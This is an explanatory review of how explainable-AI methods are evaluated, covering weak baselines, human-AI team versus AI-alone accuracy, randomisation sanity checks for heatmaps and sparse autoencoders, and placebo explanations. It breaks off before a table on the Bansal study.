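# Weak baselines in the evaluation of AI explanation methods, and the comparison of AI alone with human-AI teams

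## Explanation methods, baselines and the comparisons that test them

An explanation method produces information meant to show why an AI model gave a particular output or how the model works internally. Researchers develop these methods because a trained modern model is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI, and most of it deals with existing models. A smaller group of researchers builds models that are simple enough to understand directly, such as short lists of if-then rules, which need no separate explanation method.

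An explanation can seem plausible and please its users without helping them do a task better. To find out whether it helps, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't, and the result depends heavily on what the second group has. A doctor who sees a scan, an accurate AI's diagnosis and a coloured map of the regions that diagnosis was based on will probably do better than a doctor who sees only the scan, but the improvement may come entirely from the diagnosis.

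### Kinds of explanation and what people want from them

The best-known kind of explanation is the heatmap, or attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the model's output, such as pixels in a photograph, words in a review or the income line in a loan application. Other methods show similar examples. A radiologist might see earlier scans that the model treats as close to the present one, with their known diagnoses. Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would have reversed the output, such as the extra monthly income that would have led the model to approve the loan. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts these kinds by the question a user might ask the model. Heatmaps address "why?", counterfactuals address "how to get a different result?", and examples address "what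 else looks like this?"

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences, written before or after the answer itself. Anyone can read these explanations, but they are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. Other methods look for features inside the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network trained to reconstruct the first model's internal activations from a few active features at a time. The hope is that people can interpret each feature, which might respond to legal language or to French.

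Research has moved towards studying the inside of models faster than practice has. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, the group that includes sparse autoencoders, while 18% dealt with heatmaps and other attribution methods. But they also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in their own projects, and 70.6% of them had used attribution methods.

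Those 34 people had different goals. More than half named each of these three: understanding patterns in data, increasing trust, and debugging a model (52.9%). Moshkovitz and colleagues add auditing and decision support. The purpose matters for testing because each one has its own simpler alternative to compare explanations against. A developer hunting for a bug could read through the model's mistakes, an auditor of a language model could ask it questions, and someone making a decision with the model's help could check its confidence. Trust is an awkward goal because an explanation that makes people trust a model more harms them whenever the model is wrong.

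### Two things called a baseline

In an experiment, the baseline is the alternative with which researchers compare a method. A strong baseline is the best easily available option that the user would otherwise have. For a loan officer who already receives a model's recommendation, that option is the recommendation with a confidence score, the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Most classifiers produce this score without extra work. An officer with no AI is a weak baseline for testing an explanation, and a deliberately poor explanation is weaker still. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports evaluations of this last kind, in which participants chose between the new method and a rival explanation with grammatical errors or logical flaws.

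The literature on heatmaps also uses "baseline" in an unrelated sense. Integrated gradients, a common heatmap method, starts from a reference input called the baseline, which is supposed to carry no information and is often an all-black image. The method changes this input step by step into the real one and credits each pixel with a share of the resulting change in the model's output. The choice of baseline affects the heatmap. With an all-black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even where their blackness is what identifies the object. But this baseline is a setting inside the method, and it doesn't determine whether the experimenter then compared the finished heatmap with a strong or weak alternative.

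### Five conditions and one invented bank

An imaginary bank needs to predict which borrowers will repay. Its staff could decide unaided (human alone), or the bank could take a model's answer as final (AI alone). It could also use a human-AI team, in which a staff member makes the final decision after seeing the model's answer, the answer with its confidence score, or the answer and score with an explanation. Suppose the bank tries four of these five conditions on the same applications.

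| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 65% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Team with answer and score | 78% |
| Team with answer, score and explanation | 79% |

The team with the explanation does 14 points better than unaided staff, 1 point better than the team that had the score, and 1 point worse than the AI alone. A paper could report any of these differences as the result of the experiment without making an arithmetic error.

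The 14 points are the combined effect of the model's answer and the explanation. That is the right figure if the bank is only choosing between buying the system and leaving the staff as they are. It is nearly useless as a measure of the explanation, because the staff received the model's answer at the same time, and the answer alone accounted for 13 of the 14 points. Real experiments show a similar gap. Haag pooled studies of classification tasks and measured effects in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to how much scores vary between participants. People with an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52. They outperformed people who had only the AI's answer by 0.09. The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so one should not be subtracted from the other, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the answer.

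To isolate the explanation's effect, the bank needs the 1-point comparison, and the two teams must differ only in whether they see the explanation. If the control group sees only the model's answer, an explanation may improve results just by conveying the model's approximate confidence, which a two-digit score would also convey. People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation, whatever its content. Experimenters can check for this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model's reasons.

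Noise also makes small differences hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 78% and 79%, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would need about 26,000 independent decisions in each group. User studies are rarely close to that size. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot on real loan data in which 121 participants judged 12 applications each, for a total of 1,452 decisions across three groups. A study of that size can detect a large effect of an explanation, but if it finds none, a small one may still exist.

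A null result may also occur because the task left no room for improvement. Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, about a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, analyzes this using decision theory. An ideal reasoner who already had the facts of the case would gain nothing from an explanation computed from those facts and the model's prediction, because the explanation contains no new information about the outcome. It can help only imperfect reasoners, by making the information they already have easier to use. The ideal reasoner's score is therefore an upper limit on what people could score with any such explanation. Hullman recommends calculating, before recruiting participants, how far that limit is above the score of someone who makes the same best guess every time. If 95% of borrowers repay, a clerk who approves everyone is right 95% of the time, and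 even a perfect explanation could add only five percentage points.

The comparison with the AI alone measures how much the person's final say adds to or subtracts from the model's accuracy. If the explanation had had no effect, the team would have stayed at 78%, two points below the AI. The explanation helped by raising the team to 79%, but the result of this comparison is still minus 1. Neither of the other comparisons would have revealed that the bank gets more correct decisions by leaving its staff out.

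Comparing a team that sees only the AI's answer with the human alone measures the value of the advice. Comparing that team with one that also sees the score measures the value of the score. The 15-point difference between the AI alone and the human alone measures how much the staff stand to gain by following the model, but not how well the two would work together, because neither condition involves a team.

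### Augmentation and synergy

Write H for the accuracy of the human alone, A for the AI alone and T for the team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two outcomes that researchers often run together:

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A), when this is positive

For the bank's team with the explanation, augmentation is 79 − 65 = 14 points. Synergy, which some researchers call "complementary performance", is 79 − 80 = −1, so there is none. Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because the better of the two members is at least as good as the human. The two figures are equal when the human is the better member. When the model is better, synergy is lower, and a team can show a large augmentation while performing worse than the model alone.

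Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams mean synergy, whether or not they say so, because without it they would just use whichever of the human or the AI performs better alone. They accept augmentation as a reasonable measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the law requires a human decision, for example, the AI can't be used alone, so the useful question is how to help the human.

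### Why a team loses to its own AI

It may seem odd that a person who can see an 80% accurate answer ends up below 80%. The reason comes out when one separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the team's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and *d* its accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. Then

T = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*d*

The team beats the AI if T is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

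(1 − *a*)*d* > *a*(1 − *r*)

A human-AI team is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the model's errors than they introduce by changing its correct answers.

Suppose the bank's staff, with the explanation in front of them, have *r* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.15. Out of 1,000 applications, the model is right on 800, and the staff keep 760 of those decisions and overturn 40. The model is wrong on 200, and the staff correct 30. Together they get 790 right, or 79%, which is ten fewer than the model alone. The staff rejected good advice only one time in twenty, but good advice was four times as common as bad, so they needed to catch 20% of the model's errors to break even, rather than the 15% they caught.

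The break-even value of *d* rises steeply as the model improves. With *r* still at 0.95, the staff need *d* above 0.20 when the model is 80% accurate, above 0.45 when it is 90% accurate, and above 0.95 when it is 95% accurate. At 95% accuracy, they overturn an average of 47.5 correct answers per thousand cases, while the model makes only 50 errors. Once accuracy is slightly above 95.2%, even catching every error would not be enough to break even. The team could then match the model only by overturning fewer correct answers, but people who rarely overturn answers will also miss most of the errors.

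Testing on cases where the AI is less accurate than usual can make a team look better by comparison. Jakubik and colleagues trained a lending model that was 85% accurate, then picked test cases so that it was right on 8 of 12, or 66.7%. They did this for a sensible reason, which was to include enough wrong recommendations to see how people handled them. But by the same formula, at *r* = 0.95, a team has to catch only 10% of the AI's errors to match it when the AI is 66.7% accurate, and about 28% when it is 85% accurate. A team that beat the AI on such a sample might well be less accurate than the AI on the lender's usual cases.

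*d* is so low because people can overrule the model on the right occasions only if they have some way to identify them. Suppose that half of the bank's borrowers repay, that the errors of staff and model are unrelated to each other and to whether a borrower repays, and that each gives a plain yes or no. They will disagree on 41% of applications, and the model will be right in 28 of every 41 disagreements and the person in 13. With no other information, the best policy is to side with the model every time, which gives exactly 80% accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes the best possible combination of the two parties' information as a benchmark for teams, alongside either party on its own. In this example, that benchmark equals the accuracy of the AI alone. To do better, the staff would have to know in which disagreements they are right. They might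 know this from information the model never had, a low confidence score, or an explanation that reveals a bad reason.

This suggests looking at *r* and *d* separately, and the literature has names for failures of each. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance is accepting the AI's incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting its correct advice. In a yes-or-no task the rate of over-reliance is 1 − *d* and the rate of under-reliance is 1 − *r*. (With more than two options *d* can be lower still, because a person may reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.)

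Overall accuracy can hide both. Jakubik and colleagues consider an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The team scores 100% if people override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. How often people follow the AI is therefore a poor guide to the team's accuracy unless they follow it almost always. At a rate of 90%, the range narrows to between 56.7% and 76.7%. (The paper gives 43.3% to 77.7%, which does not follow from its own definitions.) In their pilot, participants who saw the predicted financial outcome of each option followed the AI more often than the other groups, especially when it was wrong.

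A rise in accuracy can come from the same behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people who follow a fairly good AI more often will make more correct decisions, even if they get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At the bank, staff who followed the model on a random 96.7% of applications would score 78%, and at 98.3% they would score 79%. So an explanation could raise accuracy by one point merely by making the staff more deferential. Staff who followed the model 98.3% of the time would catch about 3 of its 200 errors, while the team described earlier, also with 79% accuracy, caught 30. If the bank keeps people in the process to check the model, accuracy alone would not show that the earlier team does this about ten times as well.

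### How often researchers make these comparisons

Much of the literature reports no tests on people, so the choice of a baseline never arises. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 and found that 16 were off topic, 109 reported no human evaluation, and 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported one.

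The figure from Suh and colleagues is better treated as a minimum. Their search looked for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "experiment", "test" or "evaluation", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their 617 conference papers, though they relied on a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. By any of these counts, most proposals for explaining AI to people offer no evidence that they helped anyone.

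When researchers do run user studies, the comparisons are often poor. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyses 607 explainability papers with user studies and reports that most of the studies fall short on basics such as comparison with a baseline and the use of placebo explanations. Haag screened articles and kept 235 that described an experiment on the relevant kinds of explanation and measured how well people performed. Haag then discarded at least 82 of these, more than a third, because they had no control group of people working either unaided or with the AI's answer alone.

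Researchers leave out the AI-alone condition most readily, although in a classification task it takes almost no extra work because they already have the model's answers and need only mark them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To be included, a paper had to report results for the human alone and for the team. Only 171 of the effects, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so for the other 91% we can't tell whether the team did better than the AI would have done by itself.

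## Heatmaps and learned features compared with random substitutes

An explanation of a trained model should at least do better than a substitute that contains no information about that model. The substitute can be random numbers or the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Most versions of this comparison require few resources and no participants. Some widely used methods have failed it, and in other cases the measure of success gave the method and the substitute nearly the same score.

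### Randomising the model behind a heatmap

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap that explains what a network has learned must change when that learning is removed. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 steps, working from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmap for the same photograph and measured its similarity to the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the rest.

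In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on small images of digits and clothes, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks had learned nothing about what a seven looks like, so if their heatmaps resemble those of properly trained networks, the heatmaps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

The plainest heatmap is the gradient, which shows how much the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. It changed substantially in these tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the network's last convolutional layer, and both passed. Guided Backprop failed. It is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backprop's, failed too. (An erratum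 on the project's code page, *sanity checks saliency*, corrects an early claim that Guided Backprop did not change at all.)

Integrated gradients and a simpler related method, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, gave mixed results. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, their maps still visibly showed a bird and still scored as similar to the original maps on three of four measures. The fourth measure, which accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the class, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the photograph recognizable in the map even when the other factor is random.

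Some of the failing heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, and Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with one convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch of sky, so every pixel there gets the same value, while pixels along an edge get different values. Even random weights therefore produce an outline of the object, which a viewer can easily mistake for an explanation of the model's output.

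### Objections to the checks

Researchers still use these checks to support new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for the heatmaps of a new image classifier. But the checks have not proved to be a good way to rank methods.

One problem is the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the right thing to highlight, but it is also the only thing an untrained network could respond to. Heatmaps from trained and untrained networks may therefore agree even when the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The heatmaps covered both pictures with an untrained network but only the espresso with a trained one,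 for both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient. The evidence is example images rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. It also makes the check less useful for choosing between the two methods, because both pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps, SSIM, contains the factor

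(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which the check counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh noise each time would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of the gradient's success may have come from its noise.

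Binder and colleagues also argue that a good heatmap should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. When only the top layers are random, the lower ones still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't depend on it, so an accurate heatmap will leave it blank both before and after randomisation. This argument weakens as the randomisation reaches the lowest layers, but the noise problem remains at every stage.

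Their last piece of evidence is that two tests contradict each other. They placed blurred patches over the regions each heatmap marked as important and recorded how far the model's score fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although both do better than it in the randomisation check. The patch result would be a strong defence of Guided Backprop if covering up pixels were a neutral test.

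### Scores that favour a method

The two most popular scores that test a heatmap by changing pixels are deletion and insertion. For deletion, the experimenter replaces pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the model's score for the class falls. Insertion starts from an image with no original pixels and restores the most important ones first. Neither score is neutral, because both need something to put where the missing pixels were, such as black, grey, blur or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) call this replacement a baseline, as users of integrated gradients do with their reference image, but "filler" is less confusing here.

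Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a standard classifier and a range of fillers. The deletion ranking changed markedly with the filler. They then proved that the ranking also changes with the filler in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel with value *x* and weight *w* to zero removes *wx* from the output, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 shifts the output by *w*/2 on average, whatever *x* is.

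Suppose one pixel has value 10 and weight 1, and another has value 1 and weight 5. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 10 and 5, so the first pixel matters more. Noise that changes each pixel by 0.5 shifts the output by 0.5 and 2.5, so the second matters more. In general, when removed pixels are replaced with zeros, the best possible methods are integrated gradients, gradient-times-input and two methods that cover parts of the image. When they are replaced with noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Each ranking is correct for its own definition of removing a pixel, so a researcher who tries several replacements can nearly always find one that favours their preferred method.

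Insertion rankings were much steadier because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the classifier's training data, mostly filler with a few patches of photograph. That is a problem because the score may largely reflect how the classifier behaves on such images. No existing filler solved it, since fillers that removed more information also produced images less like the training data, and classifiers confidently assigned classes to images made only of filler. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate filler image for each model, one that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer to zero. This gives a better compromise between removing information and keeping images similar to the training data.

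Guided Backprop did best when patches were blurred, but blurring is only one of many ways to fill them. The result shows that Guided Backprop finds regions whose blurring worsens the classifier's performance. Another method might have done best with a different filler.

### Images with a known correct heatmap

If the experimenters design the images, they can decide in advance which pixels matter and need no filler. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this with tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. A classifier had to tell images of 64 by 64 pixels apart by their T-shaped and L-shaped pieces. In the simplest of four problems, a T in one corner meant one class and an L in the opposite corner meant the other. In one harder problem, the position and rotation of the pieces varied between images. In another, both pieces were always present and the class depended on whether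 they had the same contrast with the background. Each problem came with three backgrounds: plain noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs.

Clark and colleagues trained up to three types of network on each problem and required at least 80% accuracy. They scored sixteen heatmap methods by how much of the importance they assigned fell on or near the pieces. For comparison, they also scored four maps that used no model: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random numbers, and the input image itself.

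The substitutes often did as well as the real methods. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all sixteen methods on the moving pieces and on the contrast problem. It did so even though one of the scores penalises maps that mark only the outline of a piece, which puts edge detectors at a disadvantage. No heatmap method was best in every test, and networks with similar accuracy could yield very different heatmaps for the same task.

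The test images suited the Laplace filter, however. It responds to sharp changes, and a tetromino on a smooth background is nearly the only source of them. Clark and colleagues also warn that the networks could learn the moving-piece problem only when the pieces were unusually bright, which makes them easier to find than objects in most photographs. An edge detector would do much worse if the important region had no clear outline.

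The definition of a correct heatmap is also disputed. In smoothed noise, a background pixel resembles its neighbours, including those underneath a piece. A network can use the background pixel to estimate and subtract the noise under the piece, although the pixel alone carries no information about the class. Clark and colleagues count any importance given to such a pixel, known as a suppressor variable, as an error, because people usually expect a heatmap to mark things related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a suppressor highlighted, for example, may conclude that it is a sign of disease. But if the network uses the pixel, a heatmap that marks it gives an accurate account of what the network does, and some of the measured errors may be of this kind. The comparison with the edge detector still counts against using heatmaps to find the relevant object in an image.

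### Placebo explanations shown to people

When the explanation is for people, the random substitute is a placebo explanation. For *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each of ten rounds, a participant saw explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings and had to pick the one that would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

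The explanations were bar charts of the features that mattered most to a prediction, such as the number of bedrooms. Some participants saw bars from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Others saw bars from ridge or lasso regression, two simple linear models that many researchers consider interpretable on their own. A control group saw bars of random length. All the charts had the same style, and each group worked with either a basic ("dense") set of 19 features or a "sparse" set with eight more.

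| Correct choices | Random bars (placebo) | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense data | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| Sparse data | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Both | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

On the sparse data, participants shown SHAP scored 19.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and those shown meaningless bars scored 10.2 points above it, so SHAP's advantage over the placebo was only 9.3 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants, against their instructions, picked whichever model showed the smaller error on the example in front of them. That rule gives the right choice in five of ten examples on the dense data and six of ten on the sparse data, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's scores.

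SHAP's lead on the sparse data is probably real, but its 3-point lead on the dense data could easily be noise. If the eight groups were equal in size, each gave about 1,000 answers, and chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups by about two points. Ridge regression on the sparse data was 13.5 points worse than random bars, so a genuine explanation seems to have led people away from a crude rule that worked better.

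The experiment had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show whether the random bars themselves helped or hurt. The participants were also novices doing one unusual task, as Dinu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random substitute is harder to construct for sparse autoencoders. The encoder half of the autoencoder determines which features are active and how strongly. The decoder half holds a large dictionary of directions, one for each feature, and adds up the active ones. Researchers hope these directions match the features the language model itself uses, but nobody has a list of the true features to check them against.

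Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. Then they trained four current autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%.

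When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, although BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct the data well from the wrong features. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones, but TopK also did better on a benchmark with correlated features.

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had one half partly or wholly random. The frozen decoder had fixed random directions, and the frozen encoder had random patterns for activating each feature. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts close enough to turn to a given true feature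 is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant feature detects a concept, such as the language of a text, where chance is 0.50. The editing score is higher when swapping features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
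|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe what activates each feature and another predict from that description which passages would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

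The paper's summary describes the random versions as matching the trained ones, but "close behind" is a fairer description. The summary gives scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. As the table shows, the 0.69 and the 0.73 belong to different substitutes, and neither substitute does well on both tasks. Across all the models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained.

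The substitutes are also only partly random. One half of each had learned from the activations of a trained language model, so the experiment does not show that autoencoders are no better than noise. It shows that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, because versions that almost certainly could not find them scored nearly as high. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

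Randomising the language model and training the autoencoder normally is a closer parallel to the 2018 heatmap checks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and found similar interpretability scores for trained and random models. The later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this finding to "many settings". *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores on a random GPT-2, but finds that the random model's features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start. Whether features recur may therefore be a better test than whether someone can describe them.

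Training time may account for part of the problem, and longer training might widen the gap between trained and random autoencoders. According to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an autoencoder learns to rebuild its data long before its directions become more reproducible than random ones. In a small test model, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while the directions kept converging for more than 1,000 passes. Korznikov and colleagues saw the early part of this pattern. Most of the improvement in reconstruction was complete after 5% of training, while most directions were still near their starting points. They trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas in *Unstable Features* the share of reproducible features was still rising slowly at 10 billion.

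Better measures can also widen the gap between learned features and random substitutes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features from image models with human-labelled concepts. Its scores dropped clearly for untrained autoencoders and random activations, while two common measures barely moved and a third measure rose for the untrained autoencoder. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which deals with predictions about clinical trials, features from a trained autoencoder detected 58 expert-annotated attributes, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size.

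Some researchers now run the random comparison on their own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder to detect a trace that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, then repeated the analysis with random directions. The random version, tested with a single random dictionary, detected the trace about equally well. The paper therefore drops the label "SAE signature" and notes that the detector takes less compute because it doesn't require training an autoencoder.

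### What a pass leaves unproven

An explanation can beat a random substitute without being correct. Suppose a program turned a network's weights into a single number and used it to generate a random picture. The picture would change completely with any change to the weights, so it would pass the randomisation check, but it would be useless to anyone trying to understand the network.

A correct explanation may also fail to improve performance on a task. The learned features in *SAE-Audit* matched the experts' annotations three times as often as the random ones did. For predicting whether a trial would be completed, however, the paper reports only that a classifier built on the learned features was "at least as accurate" as one built on the random dictionary.

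The substitute is also rarely what a user would otherwise use. Someone checking an image classifier could run a separate object detector, which, like an edge filter, has no access to the classifier but finds the bird more reliably. Someone looking for a concept inside a language model could train an ordinary classifier to detect it. In the Airbnb study, participants could simply have picked the model with the smaller displayed error. That rule would have scored 55% over both sets of data, higher than the participants who saw ridge or lasso explanations.

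## Text highlights and fraud alerts compared with the model's score alone

When people make decisions with a model's help, the strong baseline for testing explanations is the model's answer with a confidence score. Researchers have compared explanations to this baseline in studies of crowd workers who judged reviews and exam questions, and of professional analysts who looked for fraudulent card payments.

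### Earlier studies in which the AI beat every team

By 2021, several papers had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) checked how well the AI had done alone in eight of these studies. Six of them appear below.

| Task | Human alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2019) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
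| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen in surgery (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

The AI alone did better than the team every time. The AI alone also did better in a study on loan defaults, and probably in one on a quiz game, though for the quiz game Bansal and colleagues could find only a remark that the system outperforms top players.

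In the 2019 study of fake reviews, people working alone were barely better than chance. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 23.5 points, but the AI alone was another 12.4 points more accurate. If anything, the table favors the teams, because where a paper had several experiments, Bansal and colleagues used the one in which people and AI were closest in accuracy, which left the most room for a team to do better than either alone. They found one possible exception to the pattern, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but it did not compare explanations with anything as simple as the system's own rating.

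These studies also could not show whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice, because people become more accurate just by agreeing more often with an AI that is far more accurate than they are. When people and the AI are equally accurate, following the AI more often at random does not improve people's accuracy. The test is therefore better when the AI is about as accurate as its users.

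### An AI matched to its users

Bansal and colleagues ran such a test with 1,626 crowd workers from Mechanical Turk, about 100 in each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 four-option questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was a version of the language model RoBERTa trained separately for each task.

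In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. The researchers then picked 50 reviews of each kind so that the AI was right on 42, or 84%, and left out reviews whose sentiment was unclear. The AI scored 65% on the LSAT questions.

The baseline was a team that saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues chose this over showing the answer alone, partly because the AI is often wrong when its score is low. RoBERTa's raw scores did not match its accuracy well, so the researchers corrected them using separate data, which made the baseline stronger than it would have been with uncorrected scores.

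The other teams saw the answer, the score and one of several explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. Three versions chose the words with LIME, a method that alters an input many times and records how the model's output changes. The first highlighted only the words in favour of the AI's answer, and the second also highlighted the words against it in another colour. The third, an adaptive version, added the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was below its median, in the hope that people would think harder about doubtful cases. A fourth version was also adaptive but highlighted phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand, as an upper limit on the quality of such highlights.

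No automatic method could produce usable explanations for the LSAT, so a researcher wrote an argument of up to two sentences for each option. These arguments contained no information about how the model had reached its answer. When the AI was wrong, participants saw a competent argument for a wrong option. The LSAT results therefore measure how good arguments affect people and don't test any explanation method.

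Participants learned after every item whether they had answered correctly. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so they could not earn it just by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

### What the explanations added

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data that Bansal and colleagues released. The table combines figures from both papers. For the team shown the model's score, Bansal and colleagues reported accuracy on books and the LSAT as a percentage gain, so those two entries are approximate. The last two rows are calculated from Riedl and Weidmann's totals.

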